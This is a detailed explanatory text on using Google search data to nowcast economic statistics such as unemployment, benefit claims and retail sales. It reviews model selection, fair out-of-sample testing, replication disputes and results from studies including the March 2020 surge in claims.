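A query's *inclusion probability* is the share of draws that contain it. Each draw gives an estimate for the current period, and the nowcast is the average of these estimates. A query that appears in 10% of draws contributes nothing to the other 90%, so its effect on the average is small. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide whether to keep or drop a doubtful query.

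*Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (Scott, 2017) contrasts this with LASSO. LASSO sets some coefficients to zero in its single best solution, but when its penalty is treated as a prior, every coefficient is nonzero in every posterior draw, so it provides no inclusion probabilities. Some analysts don't want exact zeros. *Nowcasting growth using Google Trends data* (Kohns and Bhattacharjee, 2023) improved on the original model for GDP with a prior that shrinks weak coefficients strongly but keeps them all.

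### Benefit claims and retail sales

Scott and Varian (2013), in *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, applied the model to weekly initial claims for unemployment benefits. Their candidates were the 100 queries that Google Correlate ranked highest, and they expected three to matter. Five of the 100 had an inclusion probability above 0.1.

| Query | Inclusion probability |
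|---|---|
| unemployment office | 1.00 |
| filing for unemployment | 0.94 |
| idaho unemployment | 0.47 |
| sirius internet radio | 0.14 |
| sirius internet | 0.11 |

Sirius is an American satellite-radio company, and searching for its internet service has no obvious connection with losing a job. The two queries probably reached the list because interest in the service rose and fell at about the same time as claims. The model limited the damage by leaving each query out of more than 85% of draws, but it did not reject them, since their inclusion probabilities were still well above the initial 3%.

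The search data added little accuracy in normal times but helped the model adjust quickly when the recession began. Scott later raised the expected number of queries from one to five. More queries entered the model, but the estimates were no more accurate.

For retail sales, Scott and Varian first gave the model the full set of categories, and the most important predictor was "Scientific Equipment". They then limited the candidates to more than 100 categories that they considered economically relevant, plus 100 queries from Google Correlate. The top two predictors were now "Home Financing", with an inclusion probability of 0.98, and "Welfare & Unemployment", with 0.80. Neither had a high correlation with retail sales, but both jumped when sales departed from their trend. A ranking by simple correlation could have missed them, although the model found them only after Scott and Varian had removed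 the implausible categories.

In the retail example, most of the 24 car categories among the candidates had low inclusion probabilities, but 61% of draws contained at least one. When several queries carry similar information, the probability is split among them, so an analyst who deletes every query below 0.5 may remove a whole subject that matters.

In these examples, Google Correlate ranked the queries using data from the whole period, including the recession, so the errors are weak evidence of how the model would have performed at the time. Varian's 2023 article, *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, presents the tools and examples that he and Scott developed after the 2012 paper. In his lecture of the same title, Varian uses a stricter test. He estimates the coefficients on data up to a chosen date and then holds them fixed, while the Kalman filter keeps updating the level as new figures arrive.

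In his lecture, Varian also compared three models of initial claims: one without queries, one with all the candidate queries, and one with only 12 plainly about unemployment, such as "michigan unemployment". All three did equally well until the recession, after which both query models beat the one without queries. For housing, he found little difference in error between using 148 commercial categories and using nine real estate categories. Where the relevant searches are obvious, choosing them by judgement appears to lose little or no accuracy.

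In *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019) tested Scott and Varian's model on series for which the relevant queries are less obvious. They used it to predict unemployment, consumer prices and consumer confidence in five countries. Each January they used Google Correlate to choose a new list of queries, based only on data up to the previous December. For the United States, they then counted the queries whose correlation with the target fell by more than half after the period used to choose them. Of 89 queries, this happened to 77 for consumer prices and 48 for consumer confidence. For unemployment it happened to only one, "spider solitaire". Niesert and colleagues suggest that people know whether they have lost their job and search accordingly, but few know the rate of inflation.

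### Crime searches and consumer confidence

In their 2012 paper, Choi and Varian estimated the Roy Morgan index, a survey measure of Australian consumer confidence. They could not guess which search categories would help, so they used spike-and-slab selection, which gave high probabilities of inclusion to "Crime & Justice", "Trucks & SUVs" and "Hybrid & Alternative Vehicles". The two vehicle categories follow the price of petrol, which is known to affect confidence in the United States. Choi and Varian had no explanation for "Crime & Justice". A ten-point rise in crime searches lowered the estimate of confidence by about 1%.

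Adding the three categories to a model that used only last month's confidence reduced the out-of-sample MAE by 9%, from 3.63% to 3.29%. This improvement does not settle whether an analyst should keep a predictor that nobody can explain.

Chance alone does not easily explain this result. The t-statistic for crime searches was −4.0, which an irrelevant series would produce about once in 8,000 tries. Google had roughly 280 categories at the time, so even after a Bonferroni correction for all of them, the probability is about 4%. But this calculation treats the months as independent, and a slow drift shared by crime searches and confidence over the seven years would make a t-statistic of −4.0 much weaker evidence against chance.

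The lower MAE is also weaker evidence than it seems. It reflects all three categories together, so crime searches may have contributed much or nothing. Choi and Varian attribute the model's largest move, a fall in spring 2008, to searches for hybrid cars. As with car sales, they may also have used the test months to choose the categories.

In Heikkinen and Heimonen's study, law and government searches gave the best nowcasts of American consumer confidence among 16 groups, with an RMSE of 6.1 against 7.2 for the next best. This appears to support a link, but their model has no lag, so the result does not show that these searches improve on last month's confidence. The direction of the relationship also differs between countries. In Australia, more searches about crime went with lower confidence, while in the United States, more searches about public safety went with higher confidence. Heikkinen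 and Heimonen propose that confidence rises when people see public safety as stable or improving, but a negative relationship would have been just as easy to explain, by saying that worried people look up crime.

That is the best argument for keeping an unexplained predictor. Explanations are easy to invent afterwards, and a nowcast needs a relation that lasts, whether or not anyone understands it. Requiring an explanation would also have excluded some useful predictors that no one expected.

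The argument against including unexplained queries is that an explanation helps the analyst judge when a change in searches is relevant. If she knows that hybrid-car searches matter because of petrol prices, she can ignore a jump that follows the launch of a popular new model. She has no such explanation for crime searches, so she can't decide whether a notorious murder trial should lower her estimate of consumer confidence, but the model will lower it anyway. More than half of the queries that Niesert and colleagues found for American consumer confidence also lost most of their correlation later, so an unexplained correlation is more likely to be a coincidence than a real relationship.

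For a target like consumer confidence, a query series whose correlation with it is unexplained should stay out of the model until it has improved estimates for months that were not used to select it. The analyst can test this by running a second model that includes the series and comparing the two models' errors as new figures arrive. If the series is added, it is still best to use shrinkage or model averaging, which limit how far one unusual month of searches can move the estimate.

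### Language models

Language models offer a way to use all the terms without choosing among them. Mulc and Steele, who work at Google, point out that a car category treats a search for a family SUV like a search for a new Lamborghini, although the searchers probably have different intentions. They used a language model to turn each term into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers in which terms with similar meanings have similar values. Misspellings and synonyms therefore end up close together. The method then has three steps:

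1. Multiply each term's embedding by the number of searches for it that week, and add up the results.
2. Rescale the total, so that it describes the mix of searches and not their number.
3. Use a neural network to turn the mix into a score between 0 and 1, and multiply the score by the total number of searches.

Their test used weekly car sales in the United States. With Google's categories as input, the model's average error in the test period was 10.9%. With embeddings, it was 7.1% for weekly sales and 3.0% for monthly sales. The model used no past sales, and for cars Mulc and Steele compared it with category-based models, so its gain over a lag model is unknown. The method needs actual counts for each term, so most analysts outside Google cannot use it.

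Language models can also sort text by relevance, which is closer to choosing queries. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) describes indicators of inflation and unemployment built from Reddit posts. A language model was notably better than word lists at finding posts about future economic developments in the euro area. An analyst could similarly use one to draft a list of search terms, including regional phrases and common misspellings, before downloading any data.

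She would have to be careful when testing that list on past years, because a model trained on text written after 2020 may know which searches surged in the pandemic. Its choices would then reflect information that no forecaster had at the time. She can avoid this by testing the list on figures that have not been released yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses such a live test for a different approach, in which GPT-5 and three other language models search the web and estimate an indicator just before its release, without a query index.

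## Testing whether queries improve the estimate

A model with queries nearly always fits past data better than the same model without them, because each added series gives the regression another coefficient to adjust. *Aggregating Google Trends* (2017) reports that, in its examples, beating an autoregressive model is easy in sample and difficult out of sample. For each past date, a fair test has to use only the figures published by then and the queries a forecaster would have chosen at the time, and compare the result with the other estimates she could have used.

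### Fix the target and the calendar

The analyst first writes down which official figure she wants to estimate and on what day she would make each estimate. In their study of benefit claims in spring 2020, Larson and Sinclair wanted to estimate the first published figure, so they took it from the Department of Labor's weekly press releases. However, they used the corrected number for Connecticut, which first reported 298,680 claims for one week in May and soon changed this to 30,000.

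The date of an estimate matters because other data keep arriving. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts the US unemployment rate from 13 labour-market series, including a Google index of searches about unemployment. The Chicago Fed publishes one forecast 7 to 10 days before the official report and a second one or two days before it. The Conference Board's consumer survey comes out on the last Tuesday of the month, usually in time only for the later forecast, so fewer alternatives to search data are available for the earlier one. If a study does not date its estimates, readers cannot tell whether the queries added information or repeated a survey that was already out.

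### Use the data as they stood

ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, holds vintages of many official series, meaning the data as they stood on past dates. Brave and colleagues tested their model on January 2018 to March 2026, first with revised government data and then with vintages. The MAE was 0.14 percentage points with revised data and 0.15 with vintages, while the RMSE rose from 0.24 to 0.31. Testing on revised data had therefore understated the large errors the model would have made at the time.

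How much revisions matter depends on the statistic. Van Norden points out in *Big Data and Fake Forecasts* that the US unemployment rate barely changes after its release, while estimates of productivity growth can change radically even years later. In *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP* (2020), Ferrara and Simoni repeated their nowcasts of euro-area GDP with vintages of GDP and industrial production and reached the same conclusions as in their pseudo-real-time test. However, that check covers only 2014 to 2016, which included no recession.

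ALFRED does not solve the problem for the search index. An analyst can obtain past search data in three ways:

- She can download the series once and cut it off at each past date, as Brave and colleagues did. Every step then uses the same sample of searches, which hides the noise that a forecaster would meet with a new download each month.
- She can request a separate window ending at each past date. The noise is then realistic, but Google draws the samples with its current methods and category rules.
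- She can use files that someone saved at the time. These are the only true vintages, and few people have them for more than a few years.

Medeiros and Pires show how unstable the separate windows can be. They requested US searches for "Refined Petroleum" in three ten-year windows that ended in January, February and March 2014. The windows shared almost all their months, yet the correlations between them ranged from 0.01 to 0.27. They deliberately chose an extreme case, a rare term in years when fewer people used Google. For "US inflation", the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, and in windows ending in 2019 they reached 0.85.

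Old and new data may also differ in level. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) cites a report that Google's change of sampling in January 2022 produced higher search volumes. A test that spans that month should show the errors before and after the change separately.

### Choose a demanding baseline

Queries should at least improve on an estimate made from past values of the statistic, but by the time an analyst has a month of search data, she may also have surveys, weekly jobless claims and other people's forecasts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* describes the Bloomberg consensus, which combines the predictions of traders, portfolio managers and academics, as the canonical benchmark in research on real-time expectations. The consensus is hard to beat partly because its contributors can look at search data too.

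The Chicago Fed results show how much the verdict depends on the baseline. Errors are in percentage points of the unemployment rate.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last month | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Eight series, including Google searches | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Twelve series (all except the consensus) | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| All 13 series | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The eight-series model leaves out the consensus, both measures of benefit claims, and official hiring and layoff rates. Its RMSE is 13% lower than the "same as last month" rule's but 36% higher than the consensus's. None of these comparisons isolates the contribution of the Google index. That would require comparing a model that uses all 13 series with one that omits only the Google index.

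Li made this kind of comparison for US initial claims and the unemployment rate in a 2016 paper. Her baseline was a factor model, which condenses many series into a few common movements. According to Coupé, she used 29 economic variables. Adding Google Trends data of the kind Choi and Varian used did not significantly improve the out-of-sample estimates, but adding Google Correlate data did. The economic variables probably already contained most of what the Google Trends categories could show about a downturn. The Google Correlate result calls for some caution, because if the queries were chosen using data from the whole period, the model had information that would not have been available at the time.

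Other researchers have compared search data with strong alternative predictors. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2012), in *The Predictive Power of Google Searches in Forecasting Unemployment*, compare an index of job searches with initial claims, the usual early indicator, and with combinations of the two. Bantis, Clements and Urquhart, in *Forecasting GDP growth rates in the United States and Brazil*, measure what search data add to traditional predictors. Ferrara writes in SKEMA's *Forecasting the present* that studies tend to find some forecasting power in Google data, but that "the jury is still out" when researchers compare those data correctly with other sources.

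### Choose the queries again at each step

Each step of the test may use only data from earlier months to screen queries, set the number of lags and the strength of the shrinkage penalty, and choose between LASSO and ridge regression.

Hindsight is harder to remove from the list of candidates. A British analyst who writes a list of job-related terms today will include "furlough", which few people would have thought of before March 2020. Starting from Google's full set of categories largely avoids this problem.

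### Separate calm periods from crises

In the Chicago Fed test, a model can have a lower RMSE than the "same as last month" rule over all 96 months just by doing better in April 2020. The US unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April, so the rule missed by 10.4 points. That miss accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the rule's total squared error over the test and more than a third of its total absolute error.

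For this reason, Brave and colleagues also averaged the errors over moving 24-month periods and applied the Giacomini–Rossi test, which checks whether one forecast's advantage changes over time. Their model's advantage over the consensus and the "same as last month" rule was statistically significant for just under two years around the pandemic, but not in more normal times. In *Nowcasting growth using Google Trends data*, Kohns and Bhattacharjee likewise split their GDP test at the end of 2019.

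It is best to set the dividing dates before looking at the errors, for example by using official recession dates, because almost any model looks good in some stretch of months picked afterwards.

### Test whether the difference exceeds chance

The *Diebold–Mariano test* compares the query model's average advantage over the baseline with how much that advantage varies from month to month. The analyst subtracts the query model's squared error from the baseline's in each month, averages the differences, and divides the average by its standard error. In a long test, a ratio above 1.64 would occur about 5% of the time if the two models were equally accurate.

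The invented furniture example, with its six test months, shows the calculation. The last two columns are for the Clark–West test, explained below.

| Month | Lag model's squared miss | Query model's squared miss | Difference | Squared gap between the estimates | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1.00 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| August | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.27 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
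| September | 22.09 | 8.41 | 13.68 | 3.24 | 16.92 |
| October | 9.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 |
| November | 3.24 | 0.16 | 3.08 | 4.84 | 7.92 |
| December | 2.89 | 0.81 | 2.08 | 6.76 | 8.84 |
| Average | 6.39 | 2.17 | 4.22 | 3.20 | 7.42 |

The average difference is 4.22 with a standard error of 2.31, a ratio of 1.83. That is below the threshold, which rises to about 2.02 with only six months of data. The query model reduced the average squared error by two-thirds, but this could still be luck, because most of the gain came from September and October.

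This simple standard error treats the months as independent. But a recession lasts several months, and the same model tends to do better in all of them, so researchers use a standard error that allows for correlation between months. Brave and colleagues allow for it over a span equal to a third of their sample.

Comparing the two models' errors is also difficult because the lag model is the query model with the query coefficient set to zero. Estimating that coefficient adds noise, so if the queries are worthless, the query model should have slightly larger errors than the lag model. If the errors are equal, the queries probably contain some information.

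The *Clark–West test* corrects for this noise by adding back the squared gap between the two models' estimates. In July the estimates were 1.0% and 1.5%, so the correction is 0.5² = 0.25. The adjusted differences average 7.42 with a standard error of 2.84, so their ratio is 2.61, which is above the threshold.

The two results are compatible. The Clark–West ratio suggests that searches contain information about furniture sales, while the Diebold–Mariano ratio shows that six months are too few to establish that this query model, with its imprecise coefficients, gives more accurate estimates. A forecaster choosing which estimate to publish should give more weight to the Diebold–Mariano test. The Clark–West result can be significant when the query model's errors are larger than the baseline's, so a study that reports it should also report both models' errors.

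### Correct for picking the best of many models

Suppose an analyst combines ten search categories with five methods to get 50 query models, none of which is truly better than the baseline. Each model's measured improvement will still vary around zero by chance, say with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of 50 independent results will typically be 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the best model will seem to reduce the error by about 11%.

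| Worthless models tried | Typical improvement shown by the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 18% |

Real models share data and make similar mistakes, so testing 50 of them gives fewer than 50 independent chances. The effect is therefore smaller than in the table, but it does not disappear.

Large model searches of this kind are common. *Nowcasting and Forecasting the Monthly Food Stamps Data in the US* (Fantazzini, 2014) compares almost 3,000 models, though it also tries alternative keywords and test periods and runs a falsification test. *In search of a job* (Borup and Schütte, 2019) builds 173 search series and gives the accuracy of its best search model as the main result. Heikkinen and Heimonen had to see the errors of all 16 of their groups before they could name law and government as the best.

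Some evidence suggests that such choices inflate published results. In *When Samples Shape Significance*, Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026), including Lusher, replicated 24 economics papers. In the published papers, 85% of the results were significant at the 5% level, compared with 55% when the data were downloaded again. The researchers also counted four signs of discretion: using several queries, transforming the data, using only part of the download, and dropping zeros. Each additional sign was associated with a t-statistic about 14% lower on fresh data, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 24 papers.

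An analyst can correct for the search in several ways:

- *Use a later test period.* She picks the winner on the earlier months and reports its error only on the later ones. In the example, the expected improvement falls from 11% to zero.
- *Report all the models.* In the Brazilian illness study by Medeiros and Pires, the average RMSE of the eight single downloads was 1,058 cases, a more honest guide to what one download would deliver than the best one's 901.
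- *Raise the threshold.* With 50 models, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.1%. This is too strict if the models resemble each other.
- *Simulate the winner's luck.* In the "reality check" devised by the econometrician Halbert White, the analyst first shifts every model's monthly advantages so that they average zero. She then redraws the test months thousands of times, in runs of consecutive months, and records the best model's advantage each time. The real winner has to exceed 95% of these values. Because she redraws the same months for every model, the method allows for similarities between them.

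### The dispute over old search data

Choi and Varian published the search data behind their 2012 paper, so others could compare it with new downloads. In October 2016 van Norden tried to recreate their unemployment index. He filtered the new data as they had and found it essentially uncorrelated with their filtered series. He guessed that Google had begun to apply a high-pass filter, which keeps fast movements and removes slow ones such as the business cycle.

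Varian replied with the raw data. He regressed a 2017 download of the welfare and unemployment category on the 2011 original and found that each was nearly a linear function of the other. Both contained the jump at the start of the recession.

Both reports can be accurate, because a filter can remove the part that two series have in common. In an invented example, two downloads share a seasonal pattern (variance 60) and slow movements, including the recession (variance 30), and each has its own noise (variance 10).

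| What the analyst compares | Shared variance | Noise variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw series | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Series without the season | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Series without the season and slow movements | 0 | 10 | 0 |

But Choi and Varian removed only the seasonal part, with the R function stl. Their filtered series should still contain the recession, so a faithful repetition should resemble the second row, not the third. A correlation near zero suggests that something else differed. Van Norden may have kept only the remainder that stl leaves after removing both the trend and the seasonal part, or the weekly data from 2011 may not have lined up with newer monthly data. Google may also have supplied different data in October 2016 than in 2017. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because a whole category covers far more searches than a rare term. Varian's comparison is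 evidence against a high-pass filter, at least for the 2017 data, because such a filter would have flattened the jump.

If a new download of a query series is a stretched and shifted copy of the old one, a nowcaster who refits the model loses nothing. A close match between the raw series is not enough to establish this, because seasonal patterns and one large jump can produce one even if the small weekly movements disagree. Initial claims are nearly a random walk, so in calm periods those small movements are all that queries can contribute.

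If van Norden's result holds for the series that enter the model, the published coefficients would describe movements that a later analyst could not find in her own data, and only the saved 2011 file would reproduce those coefficients. Running one out-of-sample test with the same code on both downloads, as in the online rerun of the car-sales example, would settle the question.

### Coupé's replication

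Coupé also retested the car-sales model. With the original data and code, he reproduced the published regression exactly. He then downloaded the searches and sales again, extended the sample to July 2017, and repeated the exercise for New Zealand. The last column of the table gives the reduction in typical in-sample error implied by his adjusted R-squared figures, which include a penalty for extra predictors.

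| Car sales | Adjusted R-squared without searches | With searches | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to 2011, original data | 0.711 | 0.808 | 18% |
| US to 2011, new data | 0.714 | 0.783 | 13% |
| US to 2017 | 0.847 | 0.864 | 6% |
| New Zealand to 2011 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 5% |
| New Zealand to 2017 | 0.767 | 0.772 | 1% |

The model's gain was smaller with newly downloaded data, and smaller still with six more years of data. The coefficient on truck searches in the United States fell from 0.95 to 0.34, although it remained significant. In New Zealand, neither search category was significant up to 2011. Coupé suggests that searches may help less in countries where people make fewer of them. The longer US sample also contains more calm years, when past sales alone predict current sales well.

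All these figures measure in-sample fit, so they probably overstate what a forecaster would have gained. Coupé expects the original findings to hold only for some places and periods. He recommends repeating the test across many countries and reporting how often queries reduce the error by the 5% to 20% that Choi and Varian gave as typical.

### Questions to ask of a study

1. Is the target the first published figure or a revised one, and on what day would each estimate have been ready?
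2. Do the lags come from vintages? Did the researchers save their search data at the time, or download it later?
3. Does the baseline include the surveys, weekly figures and consensus forecasts that were available on that day?
4. Did the researchers choose the queries, and the method, using only earlier months?
5. How large is the gain outside recessions, and how much of the total comes from one or two months?
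6. Does the query model have a lower error as well as a significant test result?
7. How many models did the researchers try, and how did the average one perform?
8. Can a reader obtain the exact search data and code?

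## Results for unemployment and benefit claims

Researchers have tested whether search data improve unemployment nowcasts in more than a dozen countries, and most report smaller errors than a model that uses only lagged values. The reported gains range from almost nothing to more than 60%. Barreira, Godinho and Melo (2013), in *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe*, caution that researchers who find an improvement are more likely to publish it.

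The gain also depends on the statistic being nowcast. Many people who file an initial claim look up how to apply shortly beforehand. The unemployment rate can rise because more people lose their jobs or because people who lost theirs long ago cannot find new ones, and the second group has little reason to look up how to claim.

### The first studies

Askitas and Zimmermann, in *Google Econometrics and Unemployment Forecasting*, studied Germany during the 2008–2009 recession. According to The New Republic's *Google As Unemployment Predictor*, they tracked phrases that someone who had just lost a job might type. These searches correlated strongly with the monthly unemployment rate, and Smith (2016), in *Google's MIDAS Touch*, notes that they also improved a forecasting model. But Google's data began in 2004, so the study had only about five years of monthly figures and one downturn.

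D'Amuri and Marcucci used an index of searches for "jobs" to predict the monthly US unemployment rate. Models with the index did better than models with initial claims in most states and in test periods that started before, during and after the recession. They also beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Their journal article, *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment* (2017), added surveys of consumers and employers to the comparison. The search models still beat most of the others, and their advantage was larger for forecasts further ahead.

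Tuhkuri (2016), in *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, reports a 40% gain for forecasts two months ahead, but notes that this was the best result from over 500 models. Picking the best of 500 worthless models could produce an apparent gain of about 15%, so luck may explain a good part of the 40%, but not all of it.

### How many months ahead searches help

Tuhkuri used simpler models on US data from January 2004 to October 2014. He combined the 13 most searched of 125 phrases about unemployment benefits into one index. "Unemployment benefits" accounted for half of the searches. His baseline used the unemployment rate from the previous month and from the same month a year earlier. He refitted both models to the latest 48 months at each step. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the unemployment rate.

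| Month estimated | 2008–2014, lags only | 2008–2014, with searches | Recession, lags only | Recession, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current month | 4.6 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| One month ahead | 7.6 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| Two months ahead | 9.5 | 9.9 | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Three months ahead | 10.4 | 11.1 | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Four months ahead | 11.1 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

Over the whole test, search data reduced the forecast error by 4% for the current month and 7% for the next. During the recession the reductions were 18% and 34%, but only the 34% reduction was statistically significant in the Diebold–Mariano test. From three months ahead, search data made the forecasts worse in both periods. The horizon may differ between countries, because Tuhkuri (2015), in *Big Data*, reports that search data in Finland improved forecasts up to six months ahead, and most at three months.

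The search model captured the first rise in US unemployment but then produced estimates that were too low. Tuhkuri attributes this to searches about claiming benefits, which reflect how many people have just lost their jobs but not how long they stay out of work. Choi and Varian's model of initial claims probably produced estimates that were too high after the recession.

Part of the small gain for the current month may be seasonal. Tuhkuri used unadjusted figures, and the lag from a year earlier had a coefficient near zero, so his baseline hardly corrected for the seasons. The search index was also unadjusted, so it could pick up seasonal movement that the baseline missed. To estimate the usual change from December to January, a model needs the rates from the previous January and the December before it, which are lags 12 and 13. Statistical criteria favoured a model with 13 lags, but Tuhkuri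 rejected it because it had too many coefficients for 130 months of data. A baseline with only lags 1, 12 and 13 would have avoided that problem.

His other checks support a real connection between benefit searches and unemployment. An index of searches for "facebook" did not improve the estimates, and the relation also held across the 50 states, though it was weaker there. He also found that searches jumped twice for reasons unrelated to the level of unemployment, in July 2010, when President Obama signed an extension of benefits, and in January 2014, when the extension ended. Controlling for both jumps made the gains about a tenth larger.

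### Four European countries

Barreira and colleagues applied the same method to Portugal, Spain, France and Italy, using monthly unemployment rates from January 2005 to August 2013. The search term was each country's word for unemployment, such as *desemprego* in Portugal, and they averaged downloads from 14 days to reduce sampling noise. The baseline used past changes in the rate. They ran three tests, covering the last 36, 24 and 12 months of the data.

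They repeated the exercise for new car registrations, using searches for the 20 best-selling brands in each country. The table shows the percentage by which searches reduced the RMSE. A negative number means the error increased.

| Country | Unemployment, 36 months | 24 months | 12 months | Car sales, 36 months | 24 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 10 | 12 | 14 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
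| Italy | 5 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | −2 | 5 | −5 | −2 | −23 | −11 |
| Spain | −28 | −30 | −8 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Barreira and colleagues conclude that searches improved unemployment nowcasts in every country except Spain, but the French evidence is weaker than this suggests. The table uses models of the unemployment rate. In models of its logarithm, adding searches increased the French error by 27% in the 24-month test and 37% in the 12-month test. A test similar to Clark–West still found useful information in the French searches, so they may contain real information that is too noisy to lower the error.

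The Portuguese and Italian gains are more consistent, but they probably overstate what a forecaster would have achieved, because the researchers chose the search terms after trial runs with data up to December 2012, which includes most of the test months.

Spain's result may have two causes. The first Spanish model was fitted to only 17 months of data. The researchers dropped the earlier months because the relation between past and current unemployment changed abruptly in early 2009. The search term may also have been wrong. The researchers tried *desempleo* and two phrases containing it, but Spaniards commonly say *paro* for both unemployment and the benefit, so an index of *desempleo* would miss many people who had just lost their jobs. *Paro* can also mean a strike or stoppage, so an analyst would have to exclude searches with those meanings.

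Searches for car brands barely improved estimates of car sales in Portugal, Spain and Italy, and made the French estimates worse. Brand names may be too broad, because someone who searches for Renault may already own one and need a garage. Tax changes also shifted purchases in ways that brand searches would not reveal. Portuguese sales jumped in December 2008 and December 2010, just before taxes rose, and collapsed the following January. Barreira and colleagues had to add variables for such months to all four countries' models. In Choi and Varian's American test, by contrast, search categories for trucks and car insurance reduced the error by 11%.

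### March 2020

Initial claims jumped from 251,000 in the week ending 14 March 2020 to 2.9 million in the week ending 21 March, and no model based on past claims could have predicted the jump. Private forecasts for the second week ranged from 1 million to 4 million.

Search data showed immediately that something extraordinary was happening, but forecasters did not know how many claims a given rise in searches implied. A model fitted to calm years greatly underestimates how much claims rise with searches. A search model like Choi and Varian's, fitted to 2014–2019, estimated only 267,000 claims for the week ending 21 March 2020.

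Aaronson, Brave and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Eye of the Storm to Predict the Wave of Covid-19*, estimated the slope from hurricanes instead. A hurricane closes businesses suddenly, and claims in the worst-hit state can rise to 20 times their usual level. The researchers took the seven costliest storms to hit the US mainland since 2004, from Katrina to Irma, and used weekly data for the six months before and after each. They then fitted one equation:

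log(state's claims ÷ US claims) = a + b × log(state's search index ÷ US search index)

Dividing by the national figures removes the seasonal patterns and trends that all states share, and a separate constant for each storm allows for differences in the size of states. The estimate of b was 1.16, with a standard error of 0.20. It stayed between 0.98 and 1.24 when the researchers left out any one storm. When they assigned each storm to a state far from its path, the estimate fell to 0.08, as one would expect if the storms caused the original result.

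With b at 1.16, a tenfold rise in searches implies about a 14-fold rise in claims. Claims rose by roughly that much, from 200,000 in the week ending 7 March to 2.9 million two weeks later. The researchers applied the equation to each state's searches and added up the results, which gave 2.9 million claims for the week ending 21 March, matching the official figure. The estimate's range was 1.0 million to 4.6 million, so the exact match was partly luck. Their estimate for the following week, 5.0 million, was off by 14%.

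The second estimate may have been too low because some people filed a week or more after searching. When the researchers added the previous week's searches to the hurricane equation, the two coefficients were 0.79 and 0.64, so the delay was substantial even after storms. In March 2020, overloaded state offices also reportedly could not process all the applications.

The table compares these estimates, in millions of claims, with those of Larson and Sinclair. The row for early state reports comes from a model that combined searches with counts that states had already announced.

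| | Week ending 21 March | 28 March | 4 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official figure | 2.90 | 5.82 | 6.20 |
| Past national claims | 0.25 | 1.70 | 4.62 |
| Search model fitted to 2014–2019 | 0.27 | 1.7 | |
| Searches, slope from hurricanes | 2.9 | 5.0 | |
| Searches and early state reports | 3.8 | 4.7 | |
| Larson and Sinclair: national searches | 0.58 | 3.74 | 7.54 |
| Larson and Sinclair: state searches | 0.26 | 2.89 | 9.24 |
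| Larson and Sinclair: emergency declarations | 0.30 | 4.27 | 6.47 |

Larson and Sinclair's search models missed most of the first jump in claims, although they used the same kind of data as Aaronson and colleagues. One reason is that Larson and Sinclair had searches only up to the Monday of the target week, while Aaronson and colleagues used the whole week's searches and so had to wait until a few days before the official release. The other is that Larson and Sinclair estimated the slope in their state model from a few weeks of data beginning in February 2020, before claims had jumped anywhere.

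The state model, which measured searches and claims relative to mid-February, had to be refitted every week, and its slope kept changing. In the version for 21 March, an increase in current-week searches equal to their mid-February level raised predicted claims by 7.2 times their mid-February level. By 25 April the coefficient was 0.9. People who had already applied probably kept searching for news of their payments, so each search came to represent fewer new claims. The search models overestimated claims in most weeks from early April onwards, by as much as 49%.

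Larson and Sinclair's best model used the order in which states declared an emergency. Washington declared first, on 29 February, and West Virginia was among the last, on 16 March. For each week after a declaration, the model estimated how much claims had typically risen in states that had already reached that week, then applied the same proportional increase to states that had declared later. In its later versions, the model estimated that claims two weeks after a declaration were about 29 times their February level.

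Over all ten weeks of the test, the MAE was 0.67 million for the declarations model, 0.93 million for past national claims, 1.18 million for state searches and 1.34 million for national searches. Adding searches to the declarations model made little difference. But declarations can improve forecasts in this way only once per emergency, and only if the emergency reaches some states before others, whereas search data are available for any shock.

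### Daily searches and 103 phrases

Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2021), in *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, combined many more phrases and tested them over a longer period. They started from "unemployment", used Google's tools to find related phrases, and kept 103 that people searched for on nearly every day. These included state-specific phrases such as "ny unemployment benefits", which help when one state suddenly accounts for most new claims. They chose the phrases using data up to the end of 2014, before the test period began.

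Each estimate used the last seven days of data for all 103 phrases and one lag of claims, a total of 722 predictors. The researchers fitted LASSO, the elastic net and three neural networks to the previous ten years of data, and refitted them every week from January 2015 to August 2020. They made ten estimates for each week, one a day, from the Monday of that week to the Wednesday of the following week, the day before the official release.

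On the first Monday, when the search data covered only the previous week, the models reduced the RMSE by about 15–30% compared with the lag model. A week later, with searches for all seven days of the target week, they reduced it by 50–63%. The lag model's RMSE on that day was about 353,000 claims, so the best network's was about 130,000. These figures are for claims without seasonal adjustment. With adjusted claims, the gains were somewhat smaller, and the linear models nearly always did best.

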